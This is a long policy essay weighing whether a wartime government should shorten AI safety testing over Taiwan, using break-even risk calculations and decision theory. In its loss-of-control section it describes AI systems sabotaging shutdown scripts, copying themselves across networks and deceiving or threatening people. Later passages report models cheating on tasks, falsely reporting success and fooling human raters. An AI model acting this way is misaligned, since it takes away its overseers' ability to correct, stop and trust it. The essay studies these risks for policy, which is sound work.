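Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people would not give a system important powers until it had proved reliable in less important work, so one that badly misunderstood its goals would fail early. This is a good reason for optimism in peacetime, but it is less reassuring in the Taiwan case because the government is proposing to skip much of that early work. The argument also depends on a system behaving the same way when the stakes are low as when they are high, and Bengio and colleagues found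 that models can increasingly tell a test from real use.

**The system has a reason to avoid shutdown.** An AI system cannot achieve its aims, whatever they are, once it is switched off. Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and there is now some experimental evidence for it. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script so that it could finish a set of math problems, in a few runs even after researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. But researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared when they made clear which instruction took priority, so the model may have been confused about its orders rather than trying to survive.

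Some goals also give a system little reason to avoid being shut down. If a model's only goal is to plan tonight's air raid well, switching it off tomorrow doesn't interfere with that goal. But armed forces want systems that the enemy cannot disable, and engineers who make a model harder for Chinese hackers to shut down could also make it harder for Americans to shut down.

**The system copies itself across networks.** Operators can cut the power to a model running in one place, but no single government can do that to a model that has copied itself to computers in many countries. Rendall and colleagues note that copying could also make AI systems far more numerous than people.

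A model trying to copy itself onto other computers would face considerable practical obstacles. A frontier model needs large amounts of specialized hardware, so it cannot run on an office laptop, and the owner of a data center might notice that someone else was using it. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested the skills that self-copying requires and found that models already had many of them, such as renting cloud computers, but struggled to pass identity checks and keep their copies running. Models have improved a lot since then, so hardware limits are now a better reason for confidence than skill limits. A wartime government might also do much of the copying itself by installing the model across its bases, ships and command networks.

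**The system is not loyal to either side.** A system with its own aims would have no particular reason to care whether China or the United States controlled Taiwan. Since either government might try to shut it down, it could have reason to disrupt both, for instance by attacking communications or feeding each false information about the other. Neutral countries would also be affected if it used their computers or damaged networks they depended on.

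Training might fail only in part. A model built to help the United States fight China could escape control and still treat China as the enemy, in which case China might suffer first and most. Some American officials might find that acceptable, but they would be betting, with little evidence, that the part of the training that made the model spare Americans had not failed too.

**The system can defeat attempts to stop it.** This step may be the hardest to assess. Some researchers expect AI to speed up its own improvement so much that it soon far surpasses humans. Rendall and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad as one of the strongest critics of that idea, and James Fearon and Paul Scharre for the point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. A system running on stolen computers would still need people to keep the power stations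 working.

On the other hand, an escaped AI system could pay, deceive or threaten people into helping it, and a war would make its task easier. The two countries best equipped to stop it would be attacking each other's networks, and each might blame the other for whatever the system did. If Beijing warned that an American model had escaped, many in Washington would suspect a trick.

This kind of catastrophe requires all five steps to happen, so modest disagreements about the chance of each step produce much larger disagreements about the chance of the catastrophe. If each step has a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 3%. At 90% each it is about 59%, and at 20% each it is about 0.03%.

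Control can also be lost more slowly, without most of these steps. Chin treats this gradual loss, which resembles the passive kind, as a separate risk from sudden loss of control. It can happen without any system copying itself or resisting shutdown, so doubts about those steps are no reason to discount it. Gradual loss does leave more time to notice the problem, and a government could take back some decisions after the war if it still had people who knew how to make them.

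### Estimates of the probability

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Biddle reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher who stayed at the company, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10%. According to The Straits Times, that figure was for the next decade. People at AI companies know the technology unusually well, but some joined because they were already worried about AI, and others may avoid thinking about dangers that would make their work hard to justify.

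In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, asking randomly chosen groups of them differently worded questions about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a tournament in 2022 that included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. For a smaller study in 2023, it had 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk discuss the subject at length.

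| Who gave the estimate | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, another group in the same survey | 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control AI | 10% (median) |
| AI specialists in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
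| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| People concerned about AI, in the smaller study | 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% (median) |
| Skeptics in the smaller study | 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% (median) |
| Hubinger | 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% |

After weeks of discussion, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the skeptics'. The skeptics had spent those weeks studying the arguments, so a difference in knowledge about AI doesn't fully explain the gap. Researchers in the 2023 survey also disagreed widely. Their average answer to the general question was about 16%, far above the median of 5%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

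The wording mattered too. Failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second figure in the table should not be higher than the first. Yet it was twice as high, which is one reason to be cautious about trusting such estimates.

The surveys are also getting old. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect this within a decade. Faster progress leaves less time to solve safety problems, so some respondents would probably give higher risk estimates today. Others might give lower ones after three years of people using far more capable models without a catastrophe.

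All these figures cover the danger from every AI system in the world over many years. A government deciding whether to cut three months of safety work on one model needs to know how much that cut would add to the danger, and none of these surveys included that question.

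## The calculation when a failure would ruin both sides

A country fights to protect its people, its territory and its way of governing itself. An AI system that escaped human control and overpowered every government would take these from the winner as well as the loser. Many people conclude that officials cannot weigh this danger against a better chance of victory the way they weigh the risk of aircraft crashes, because such a failure would destroy whatever the victory had gained.

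Rendall and colleagues make this argument about a peacetime race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. They see three dangers in such a race, which are being overtaken by the rival, provoking a war and losing control of the AI. They think racing makes loss of control more likely because a very capable system is faster and easier to build than one that is also safe. Governments in a hurry would spend less time on alignment research, keep more of their work secret and find it harder to cooperate on safety, and the least careful developer might decide the outcome for everyone.

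They also quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The three warn that officials who reason this way about AI might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind a rival.

Much of this plausibly carries over from a race to a war, though the evidence is thin. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that fighting could make loss of control more likely and more harmful. Armies might deploy poorly controlled systems and give them dangerous powers in places where people would struggle to notice or repair a failure. But the paper presents this as the most speculative of its three hypotheses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that AI, unlike earlier weapons, can change how armies decide what to do as well as what they can do. A government that relies on AI to win might solve "a bad problem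 with an even worse one".

Most people who say that nobody can weigh loss of control against victory probably mean that the harm is so great that only a very small risk could be worth running. Taken literally, their claim would rule out even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing control, and a government that believed it could hardly allow frontier AI in peacetime either. On the weaker reading, the largest acceptable risk can be calculated once someone has decided how bad the catastrophe would be.

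### The break-even risk

The break-even risk is the largest added chance of catastrophe that the expected gain from cutting safety work can justify. The calculation from the national standpoint sets the country's loss at 0 if it wins the war, 1 if it loses and K if there is a catastrophe. If K is 10, a catastrophe would be ten times as bad for the country as defeat. The right value of K is a separate and difficult question, so K can be any number for now.

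Let q be the chance of winning if the country finishes the safety work. If it cuts the work, its chance of winning rises to q + g, provided no catastrophe happens. Cutting the work also adds a chance p of a catastrophe, which would replace whatever result the war would otherwise have had. The expected losses are then:

- with the safety work: 1 − q
- without it: pK + (1 − p)(1 − q − g)

Cutting the work pays when the loss without it is smaller than the loss with it. Rearranging gives the condition

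p < g / (K − (1 − q − g))

and the right-hand side is the break-even risk.

Suppose the unfinished model would raise one side's chance of winning the Taiwan war from 50% to 60%. The table shows the break-even risk for that case, for a country close to losing, and for an imaginary weapon that turns certain defeat into certain victory.

| K | Chance of winning rises from 50% to 60% | From 10% to 20% | From 0% to 100% |
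|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.04% | 1.09% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 1% |

Even in the first case, where K is 1 and a catastrophe is no worse than defeat, there is a limit to the risk worth accepting, because a catastrophe would also strike in wars the country was going to win. Imagine 600 wars. With the safety work done, the country wins 300 of them. Without it, the country would win 360 if nothing went wrong, but a catastrophe in one of every six wars would ruin 60 of those victories, leaving 300. Any higher risk would leave the country with fewer victories than if it had waited to finish the safety work.

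The calculation assumes that a catastrophe is equally likely in wars the country would have won and wars it would have lost, which may be too generous. At Loos the gas blew back on the same days that it failed to hurt the Germans, and a model capable enough to win a war is probably also more capable of escaping. If catastrophes happened only in wars the country would otherwise have won, the break-even risk in the first case would be 10% when K is 1. When K is 10, it would only drop from 1.04% to 1%.

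Being close to defeat justifies taking much more risk only if a catastrophe would be about as bad as defeat. In that case, a losing government can reasonably argue that it has nothing left to lose. The break-even risk is 50% for the country with a 10% chance of winning, because most catastrophes would only replace a defeat. But if a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as defeat, that country can accept barely more risk than the one with an even chance of winning.

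The last column gives the upper limit on the break-even risk, which is 1/K however useful the model is, as long as a catastrophe is at least as bad as defeat. Officials who accepted a 10% risk of losing control would therefore have to believe that losing control was at most ten times as bad as defeat, even if the model turned certain defeat into certain victory. If the model only raised the chance of victory from 50% to 60%, they would have to believe that it was at most 1.4 times as bad. Someone who would rather die than live under enemy rule may believe that, but officials who do should have to say so.

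### When there is already some danger

A country at war would not start from zero risk. If there were already a 5% chance of catastrophe, perhaps because the government was using other frontier models, that would barely change how much additional risk the country could accept. With K at 10, the limit on additional risk would fall from 1.04 percentage points to 0.99. A better chance of winning is worth nothing in the 5% of cases where the catastrophe happens anyway, so the expected gain from haste and the limit on additional risk both shrink by 5%.

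A few extra percentage points of risk do nearly as much harm in an already dangerous world as they would in a safe one. The existing danger therefore doesn't support officials who argue that the increase hardly matters, or critics who argue that a fixed allowance of risk has been used up.

The same arithmetic can favor doing more safety work in the middle of a war. If K is 10 and more work could remove the 5% risk entirely, the country should be willing to let its chance of winning fall from 50% to as low as 2.5%. A government probably wouldn't do this. It might think a catastrophe would be much less than ten times as bad as defeat, it might doubt that the risk is 5% or that the work would remove it, or it might be bad at this kind of reasoning.

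### Why sharing the harm is not enough

The national calculation does not include harm to the enemy. Imagine two AI failures that would do equal damage to the United States, one of which would also ruin China. K is the same for both, so the break-even risk is the same too. If anything, the failure that ruined both countries might be slightly less bad for the United States, because China could not take advantage of the American collapse.

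Shared harm therefore does not by itself make the gamble irrational for a self-interested state. The gamble can be irrational because the harm would be very large, the country could never recover from it, and it would wipe out the value of winning. Shared harm often has these features. After an ordinary disaster a country can buy food and machinery from its neighbors, but if every country has collapsed, nobody is left to sell them. The harm to others then makes the country's own harm more permanent, so K should be higher.

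The harm also has to be large compared with what is at stake in the war. Gregory Kavka made a similar point about nuclear threats in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987). The philosopher Douglas Lackey had argued that a government could justify threatening nuclear retaliation only if the threat was nearly certain to work. Kavka replied that the acceptable risk also depends on the gravity of the attack the threat prevents. Similarly, a government fighting off annihilation can justify more risk of losing control than one fighting over a stretch of border, even if the catastrophe would be identical.

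People who are willing to risk their own lives for their country are not necessarily willing to risk everyone's. McMahan (1986) argues in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* that each person may be willing to die only on the assumption that others will survive, including people not yet born. The permanence of the harm therefore also undermines the argument that a whole nation could choose to run the risk together, as soldiers do and are admired for doing.

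Sharing the harm does change what each side wants the other to know. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state has an interest in its rival losing control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to pass on whatever it learns about alignment. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. An American government fighting China might likewise benefit from telling Beijing how to keep a model under control, provided the method did not also make the model a better weapon.

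Some people instead see the danger as a reason to get ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could spend part of it on safety. If he is right, defeat would be worse than it looks, because a more careless country would then make the most dangerous decisions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use its lead this way, since the Trump administration has said it wants to dominate AI but has shown little interest in alignment. They also doubt that China would stand by while an American lead grew. The argument is weaker still as a reason to cut safety work during a war, because the country would be giving up safety now in the hope of restoring it later.

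### Counting everyone

During the Cold War, people argued about whether it would be better for Americans to be red or dead. McMahan objected that the question was too narrow because Americans' interests are not the only ones that count. The national calculation for AI is too narrow in the same way, and counting everyone's interests changes both the gain from winning and the harm from an accident.

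The gain usually shrinks, because one side's victory is the other side's defeat and only the net difference counts. If defeat would be equally bad for the United States and China, and nobody else had a stake in the result, shifting ten percentage points of the chance of victory from one to the other would produce no net gain, so the break-even risk would be zero. In a real war the result matters to others too, above all to the people of Taiwan, so one side's victory may well be better overall.

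The calculation counts more harm when it includes people everywhere. Roughly one person in 24 lives in the United States. If a catastrophe would be as bad for everyone else as for each American, the total harm is about 24 times the harm counted in the national calculation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American defeat would do 1 unit of harm to Americans and 0.2 to the Taiwanese, and that an American victory would do 1 unit of harm to the Chinese. An American victory is then better for the world by 0.2. If a catastrophe would do 10 units of harm to Americans, it would do about 240 to the whole world, or 1,200 times the benefit of victory. Substituting 1,200 for K in the formula gives a break-even risk of about one in 12,000, compared with about one in 96 in the national calculation. Most of the change comes from counting the 23 other people in the world for every American, but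 the fivefold drop in the value of victory also matters.

Taking the impartial standpoint does not always lead to more caution. If the enemy intended to enslave much of the world, people in many countries would have a stake in its defeat, so counting them would increase the gain from winning as well as the harm from an accident. If everyone had as much at stake as Americans did, the break-even risk would return to about 1%. McMahan did not think this was true of the Cold War. He suggested that life under Soviet domination might have been no worse for many of the world's people than the life they already had, though he admitted that this was hard to establish. A war over Taiwan would probably matter less to most people than a Soviet conquest of the world, even though the island makes many of the most advanced computer chips.

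Both versions of the calculation simply add up gains and harms, and leave aside whether bystanders agreed to the danger.

### Is expected value the right rule?

All of these figures rely on expected value, which is worrying because a government gets only one outcome, unlike an air force that trains thousands of pilots. If the government loses control of a superintelligence, it cannot try again.

Broome (2013), in *A small chance of disaster*, defends a version of the rule called expected utility theory, where "utility" means how good an outcome is. He accepts that the option it favors may not be the most likely to turn out best, since a small chance of disaster can matter most. He adds that someone has to make a moral judgment about how bad the disaster would be. On this view, if a catastrophe is permanent, that is a reason to make K larger, and once K is large enough, no different rule is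 needed.

Others think a cautious person should go further. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two reasons to pay extra attention to the worst case. First, the probabilities may be unknown. If estimates of the added risk in the Taiwan case ran from 0.01% to 3%, a government that disliked such uncertainty would act as if the figure were close to 3%, and with K at 10 it would finish the safety work. Second, a person may reasonably give more weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. Someone who prefers saving 100 people for certain to a 51% chance of saving 200 is not obviously making a mistake. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) notes that the standard axioms of rational choice do not require anyone to maximize the expected number of lives saved, even if each extra life is worth as much as the last.

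Relying on expected utility can also leave a government with too little protection. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, found that policies chosen by formal expected-utility calculations can fail to prevent catastrophes, even when prevention would have been fairly cheap. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that counting expected deaths understates how bad a global catastrophe would be by the standards of anyone averse to risk.

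### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

In 1980 Kavka proposed a rule for this kind of choice. He thought nuclear deterrence carried a smaller risk of a worse disaster, nuclear war, while unilateral disarmament carried a larger risk of a lesser one, Soviet domination. He assumed that people could rank the probabilities and the harms but couldn't put reliable numbers on them. Under his disaster avoidance principle, as McMahan quotes it, the rational choice in that situation is the one that "minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". Kavka concluded that this favored deterrence.

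The principle allows more risk in the AI case than it first appears to. A country that cares only about avoiding both defeat and loss of control is treating them as equally bad, which is the case where K is 1. Its government could then accept up to a 16.7% chance of losing control of its AI in order to raise its chance of victory from 50% to 60%. The principle therefore doesn't suit someone who thinks loss of control would be far worse than defeat.

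The principle also may not give an answer at all. Officials might be confident that haste would make defeat less likely and loss of control more likely. But ranking the options by the chance of each disaster does not tell them which change is bigger, so they cannot say which option has the lower total chance of disaster. McMahan raised much the same problem about deterrence. Each policy left some chance of both disasters, and without numbers nobody could be sure which policy had the lower total.

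McMahan preferred a different rule. Roughly, one policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it also makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely, as long as the increase is not much larger than the decrease and nothing else outweighs the benefit. If cutting safety work adds 12 percentage points to the risk of losing control, finishing the work would avoid that increase but raise the chance of defeat by about 15 points. McMahan's rule seems to favor finishing the work, while Kavka's favors cutting it.

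But if haste adds only one point of risk, finishing the work raises the chance of defeat by about ten times as much as it lowers the chance of catastrophe. McMahan's rule then no longer clearly supports caution. He says that the worse nuclear war is than domination, the more added risk of domination people should accept to prevent nuclear war. That seems right, but applying it requires deciding how much worse one disaster is than the other, so the answer again depends on K.

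Both philosophers admitted exceptions. Kavka conceded that if nuclear war was likely under deterrence, making disasters less severe would matter more than avoiding them altogether. McMahan allowed that if disarmament made Soviet domination nearly certain, it might be rational to keep the weapons. These concessions make the two rules look like rough versions of expected value for people without reliable estimates, rather than rivals to it.

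### Rules that refuse to trade

A stricter government might compare only the worst possible outcome of each option, a rule philosophers call maximin. The rule often favors neither option, though it seems to favor safety work. If safety work still leaves a small chance of losing control, the worst outcome is the same with or without that work, and the rule treats a 1% risk the same as a 50% risk.

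A side could also refuse any increase in the risk of catastrophe. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) describes experiments that offered people a reward for taking one pill from a stack that contained a deadly one. Some refused however large the stack was. Expected utility theory cannot explain that answer, even for a very cautious person, because as the chance of death approaches zero, taking a pill becomes almost the same as simply getting the reward. The people who refused also presumably accept a small risk of death for much smaller rewards, such as when they cross a road. Their refusals may be irrational, or they may be evidence that the theory misses something about how people see catastrophe.

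Governments would struggle even more to live by such a rule. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved that two plausible versions of the precautionary principle are hard to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and more ordinary goods. Nearly everything a government does with AI, including buying more of it for hospitals, might slightly change the risk of catastrophe. Someone could keep the rule and give up those benefits, but very few people who want more AI safety work want that.

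The cautious option isn't always obvious, either. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* gives the example of slowing AI research, which might help prevent human extinction or might delay large improvements in millions of lives. In a war, a general who wants to use a model immediately will also say that he is trying to prevent a disaster.

### When tiny chances decide everything

If expected value survives these challenges, it faces the opposite objection, that it makes people too cautious, because even a tiny chance of a large enough harm outweighs everything else. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it for harms as the claim that, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

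An estimate that is probably wrong can still dominate an expected-value calculation if it is large enough. Nick Bostrom has estimated that civilization could one day support 10^52 happy lives. If there is even a 1% chance that he is right, lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a percentage point has a higher expected value than saving a billion people today. The break-even risk could be affected in the same way. Suppose a war cabinet is 99% confident that K is 10, but sees a 1% chance that counting future generations makes it a million. The average is then about 10,000, which lowers the break-even risk by a factor of a thousand, from about 1% to one in 100,000.

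Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, recommending that someone give up a certain good, however great, for a minuscule chance of something vastly better. It may be timid, allowing someone to pass up any gain, however large, to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Or it may reject the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Expected value's strange conclusions in extreme cases are therefore not enough to reject it, because the alternatives lead to strange conclusions too.

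Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, points out that it is hard to dismiss small chances of preventing extinction, for example by ignoring all chances below some threshold, without also undermining the case for wearing a seat belt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors. The chance that a seat belt will save someone's life on a single short drive is far below one in a million, and it still makes sense to wear one. But Kokotajlo also thinks it would be naive to put preventing extinction above everything else if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

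The break-even risks for a K of 10 or 100 are far less extreme, at 1% and 0.1%, and people routinely take precautions against dangers that small. The complaint about fanaticism is therefore weak against a government that refuses a 2% risk of losing control because it thinks losing control would be ten times as bad as defeat. It is much stronger against someone who reaches a K of a million by counting trillions of possible descendants and then forbids a risk of one in a million.

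Counting enormous harms does not always support caution, either. A general could claim there is a tiny chance that defeat would lead to a permanent world dictatorship, and multiply that chance by the same trillions of descendants. A calculation that includes vast harms from an accident must also include vast harms from defeat, and K could then be much smaller than a million.

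## Whether less safety work improves the chance of winning

The break-even risk depends on how much cutting safety work improves the chance of winning. The examples so far use an improvement of ten percentage points, but the real one could be much smaller. If it is zero, cutting safety work is not worth any added accident risk, however bad defeat would be.

Better AI probably helps a country win a war, but the argument for haste depends on the narrower claim that skipping safety work helps. That is true only if the safety work is delaying a system the armed forces could use before the war ends, and if the system would perform well enough without that work.

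### The case for speed

The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* recounts a debate among Harvard students in early 2026 about whether American policy was enough to protect the country. The team defending the policy argued that falling behind technologically was the most dangerous risk, and that acting on an imperfect strategy was better than waiting for a perfect one. The other team replied that speed alone does not produce security, though both teams agreed that faster development was crucial.

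Defense officials argue along the same lines. The Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, put the worry better in 2016, when he asked how the United States would respond if a rival's fully automated weapons made faster decisions, "even if they're bad", than Americans working with machines (quoted in Scharre, 2021, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*). A mediocre decision made in time can be better than an excellent one made too late, for example when a ship has 30 seconds to shoot down a missile.

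Enemies also adapt, so a weapon may be most useful when it is new. Daniel Patt, a defense researcher, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, hit about 70% of its targets when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, Russian jamming had cut the rate to 6%. A system that spends three months in testing might reach the front after the enemy has changed what it was built to beat. But more testing against jamming might have made the shell harder to defeat.

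An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* argues that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them to military data and command systems, and a three-month lead in model quality can "disappear quickly". This is a good reason to adopt existing models quickly, but it gives little reason to rush the development of a better one, because it implies a better model matters less than people think.

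### Faster targeting and scarce missiles

The campaign against Iran is the best recent evidence that AI can speed up a war. Kane and Chaudhry report that when the Pentagon used Claude through Maven, its targeting software, the pace of operations was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

But the number of strikes doesn't measure their success, and nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct. In the latest public test results, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. It may have improved a great deal since then.

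Whether speed makes up for mistakes depends partly on how many weapons a country has. Suppose targeting software can identify 1,000 objects a day at 60% accuracy, while analysts can identify 200 at 84%. With unlimited missiles, the country would hit 600 real targets using the software and 168 using the analysts. With only 200 missiles, it would hit 120 using the software and still hit 168 using the analysts.

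A war over Taiwan would probably resemble the second case more. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran 24 wargames of a Chinese invasion for *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). In these games, the United States typically ran out of long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week.

Armed forces also have a long record of expecting too much from new technology. In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung recall that US Army leaders expected electronic sensors to transform the war in Vietnam, but the Viet Cong found fairly simple countermeasures. After the 1991 Gulf War, makers of laser-guided bombs claimed that one bomb could destroy one target. Government auditors found that destroying a target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided bombs.

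*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* offers several explanations for this optimism, including the US military's "can-do" culture and program managers who exaggerate to win funding. A war cabinet would rely largely on people like these to estimate what a new model could do, so it should probably assume that the true benefit is smaller than they estimate.

### Weapons that skipped their tests

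Before entering the Second World War, the US Navy hardly tested its Mark 14 torpedo with live warheads, largely to save money. Clay Blair describes the results in *Silent Victory* (1975). The torpedoes ran about ten feet too deep. Their magnetic exploders often went off early or not at all, and the backup exploders could fail on a direct hit. Some captains secretly disabled the magnetic exploders, and in June 1943 Nimitz ordered his submarines to stop using them. The Navy took almost two years of war to correct the main faults, and its submarines sank fewer ships in that time than they could have with a properly tested torpedo.

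Schedule pressure also reduced testing of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Scharre notes that its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. The Osprey did not go to war until 2007, so skipping the tests hardly sped up its deployment. Scharre argues more broadly that a military can be slow overall and still test too little. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet took 25 years from initial concept to first deployment.

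Failures like these are easier to remember than hurried weapons that worked. One that worked was the GBU-28, a bomb for destroying deep bunkers that the US Air Force built out of old artillery barrels during the Gulf War. The Air Force developed it in a few weeks, tested it very little, and dropped two on an Iraqi bunker. But the ceasefire came the next day, so the bomb can't have done much to win the war. Engineers could also check the main ways a single-purpose bomb might fail in a couple of tests, whereas a general-purpose AI model can fail in far more ways.

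Soldiers may also stop using a system that fails, as the submarine captains did with their exploders. Kane and Chaudhry argue that squeezing evaluation into 30 days can defeat its own purpose, because operators bypass systems they don't trust. The Pentagon's last two directors of operational testing warned in War on the Rocks (2025) against fielding software without rigorous testing, a few months after Hegseth cut the testing office's staff roughly in half. They had seen more weapons fail than most officials do, though running that office may also have inclined them to think testing important.

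### When the model is working toward something else

A misaligned model can perform badly for its own side without escaping control. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines this problem in *Off Target* (2026). In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a robotic arm to grasp objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so it looked to the people watching as though it had grasped the object.

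Similarly, if officers rewarded a military model for targets they approved quickly, it might learn to propose targets that look convincing on a screen, whether or not they matter to the enemy. Making that model more capable would make it better at convincing officers. Misalignment therefore differs from ordinary unreliability, which usually shrinks as models improve.

Current models cheat on tasks fairly often. CNAS (2026) reported in July that at least one in six of frontier models' successes on the hardest tasks set by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, involved cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested either cheated or tried to. A faked result on a programming task wastes a few hours of an engineer's time, but if a model defending a military network falsely reported that it had removed an intruder, a commander could be left relying on a system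 the enemy controlled.

War may expose faults that testing missed. *Off Target* points out that conflict involves many situations unlike those in training, and that an enemy will deliberately create more of them. Foreign Policy (2026) adds that general-purpose models are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. Shortening the testing period would leave less time to find these weaknesses, while Chinese or American hackers would have a strong reason to look for them.

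Companies and armed forces still get a lot of work out of models that sometimes cheat, especially when someone checks the results. But the chance of failure reduces the expected benefit. Suppose the unfinished model would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 60% if it worked, but has a one-in-five chance of failing badly enough to lower it to 40%. The average chance of winning is then 56%, so the benefit is six percentage points instead of ten. If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as defeat, the break-even risk falls from about 1% to 0.6%. If the model were as likely to fail as to work, the break-even risk would be zero.

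### Superiority and endurance

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, made an early case in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that better technology is not the same as greater security. He wrote that deterrence, which is often used to justify military superiority, reduces "attacks, not accidents", and that a country pursuing superiority should expect to lose control of some of what it creates. Other countries also tend to copy new technology quickly, and they may handle it less carefully.

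This last point can matter even in a short war. Copying usually takes time, but a thief who obtains a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, can copy the whole model almost at once. If a government skipped security work to get the model sooner, the enemy might end up with the same model.

Danzig mainly warned that superiority has downsides. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Jackson (2026) goes further and argues that managing AI risk well can itself be a source of national advantage. Jackson compares the race to build advanced AI to a sprint followed by a marathon. In the marathon, countries benefit from using AI but also suffer from the accidents it causes, so a country that loses the sprint could still come out ahead if its accidents do less harm. Jackson notes that neither the US AI Action Plan nor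 China's main AI policies treat risk management as a way to gain an advantage.

In Jackson's illustration, the runner-up starts later but loses 5% less to accidents than the winner does. The time it needs to catch up depends on the size of those losses. Suppose accidents wipe out 80% of the winner's gains from AI, and the runner-up starts three months later. The winner then keeps 20% of its gains and the runner-up keeps 24%, so the runner-up draws level 18 months after the winner starts. If the winner loses more to accidents than it gains, the runner-up is ahead from the first day because it hasn't started and has no losses yet.

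Eighteen months could be too long to wait in a war. A country that lost its fleet in the first month would benefit little from a better accident record the following year. Jackson is writing about long-term competition between countries and companies, where the argument is much more convincing. One of the paper's recommendations, keeping ways to run important systems without AI, still makes sense for a short war. A ship's crew that can still plan and navigate by older methods is better protected against both a faulty model and an enemy that destroys the data center running it.

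### How long wars and models take

Safety work can stop a country from winning only if the delay it causes is long compared with the war. The CSIS invasion games covered about three to four weeks of fighting, but a wargame ends when its designers stop it, and a real war might go on longer. When CNAS ran a Taiwan wargame for *Dangerous Straits* in 2022, neither side had the advantage after the first week, which suggested a longer conflict. A blockade could also be slow, since CSIS estimated in *Lights Out?* (2025) that Taiwan's coal would last about seven weeks and its oil about 20.

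The public figures on how long it takes to build and check a model are older. In 2024, Meta described how it trained Llama 3.1. OpenAI said how long it had spent making GPT-4 safer in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), and the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had since shortened its testing.

| Activity | Time |
|---|---|
| Fighting in the CSIS invasion games | 3 to 4 weeks |
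| US campaign against Iran, 2026 | 38 days |
| Part of Llama 3.1's main training run that Meta analyzed | 54 days |
| OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4 after training | More than 6 months |
| Testing of some later OpenAI models, according to the Financial Times | Days |
| Pentagon's target for fielding a publicly released model | 30 days |
| Security approval for a system on a Pentagon network, according to Kane and Chaudhry | Often 12 to 18 months |

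A country that began training a new frontier model on the first day of a four-week war would probably still be training it when the war ended, so skipping every safety test would not make the model ready in time.

The Taiwan example is harder because the model already exists. Cutting safety work from three months to two weeks could determine whether the model is ready before the war ends, so the case for haste is strongest here.

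Even so, security approval may delay the model more than testing does. That approval checks whether a system would endanger the network it runs on, not whether the model does its job properly. Kane and Chaudhry want the Pentagon to grant provisional approval much faster while keeping an independent test of what the model can do. If approval normally takes a year, speeding it up would save far more time than cutting safety work from three months to two weeks.

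### The cost of Anthropic's delay

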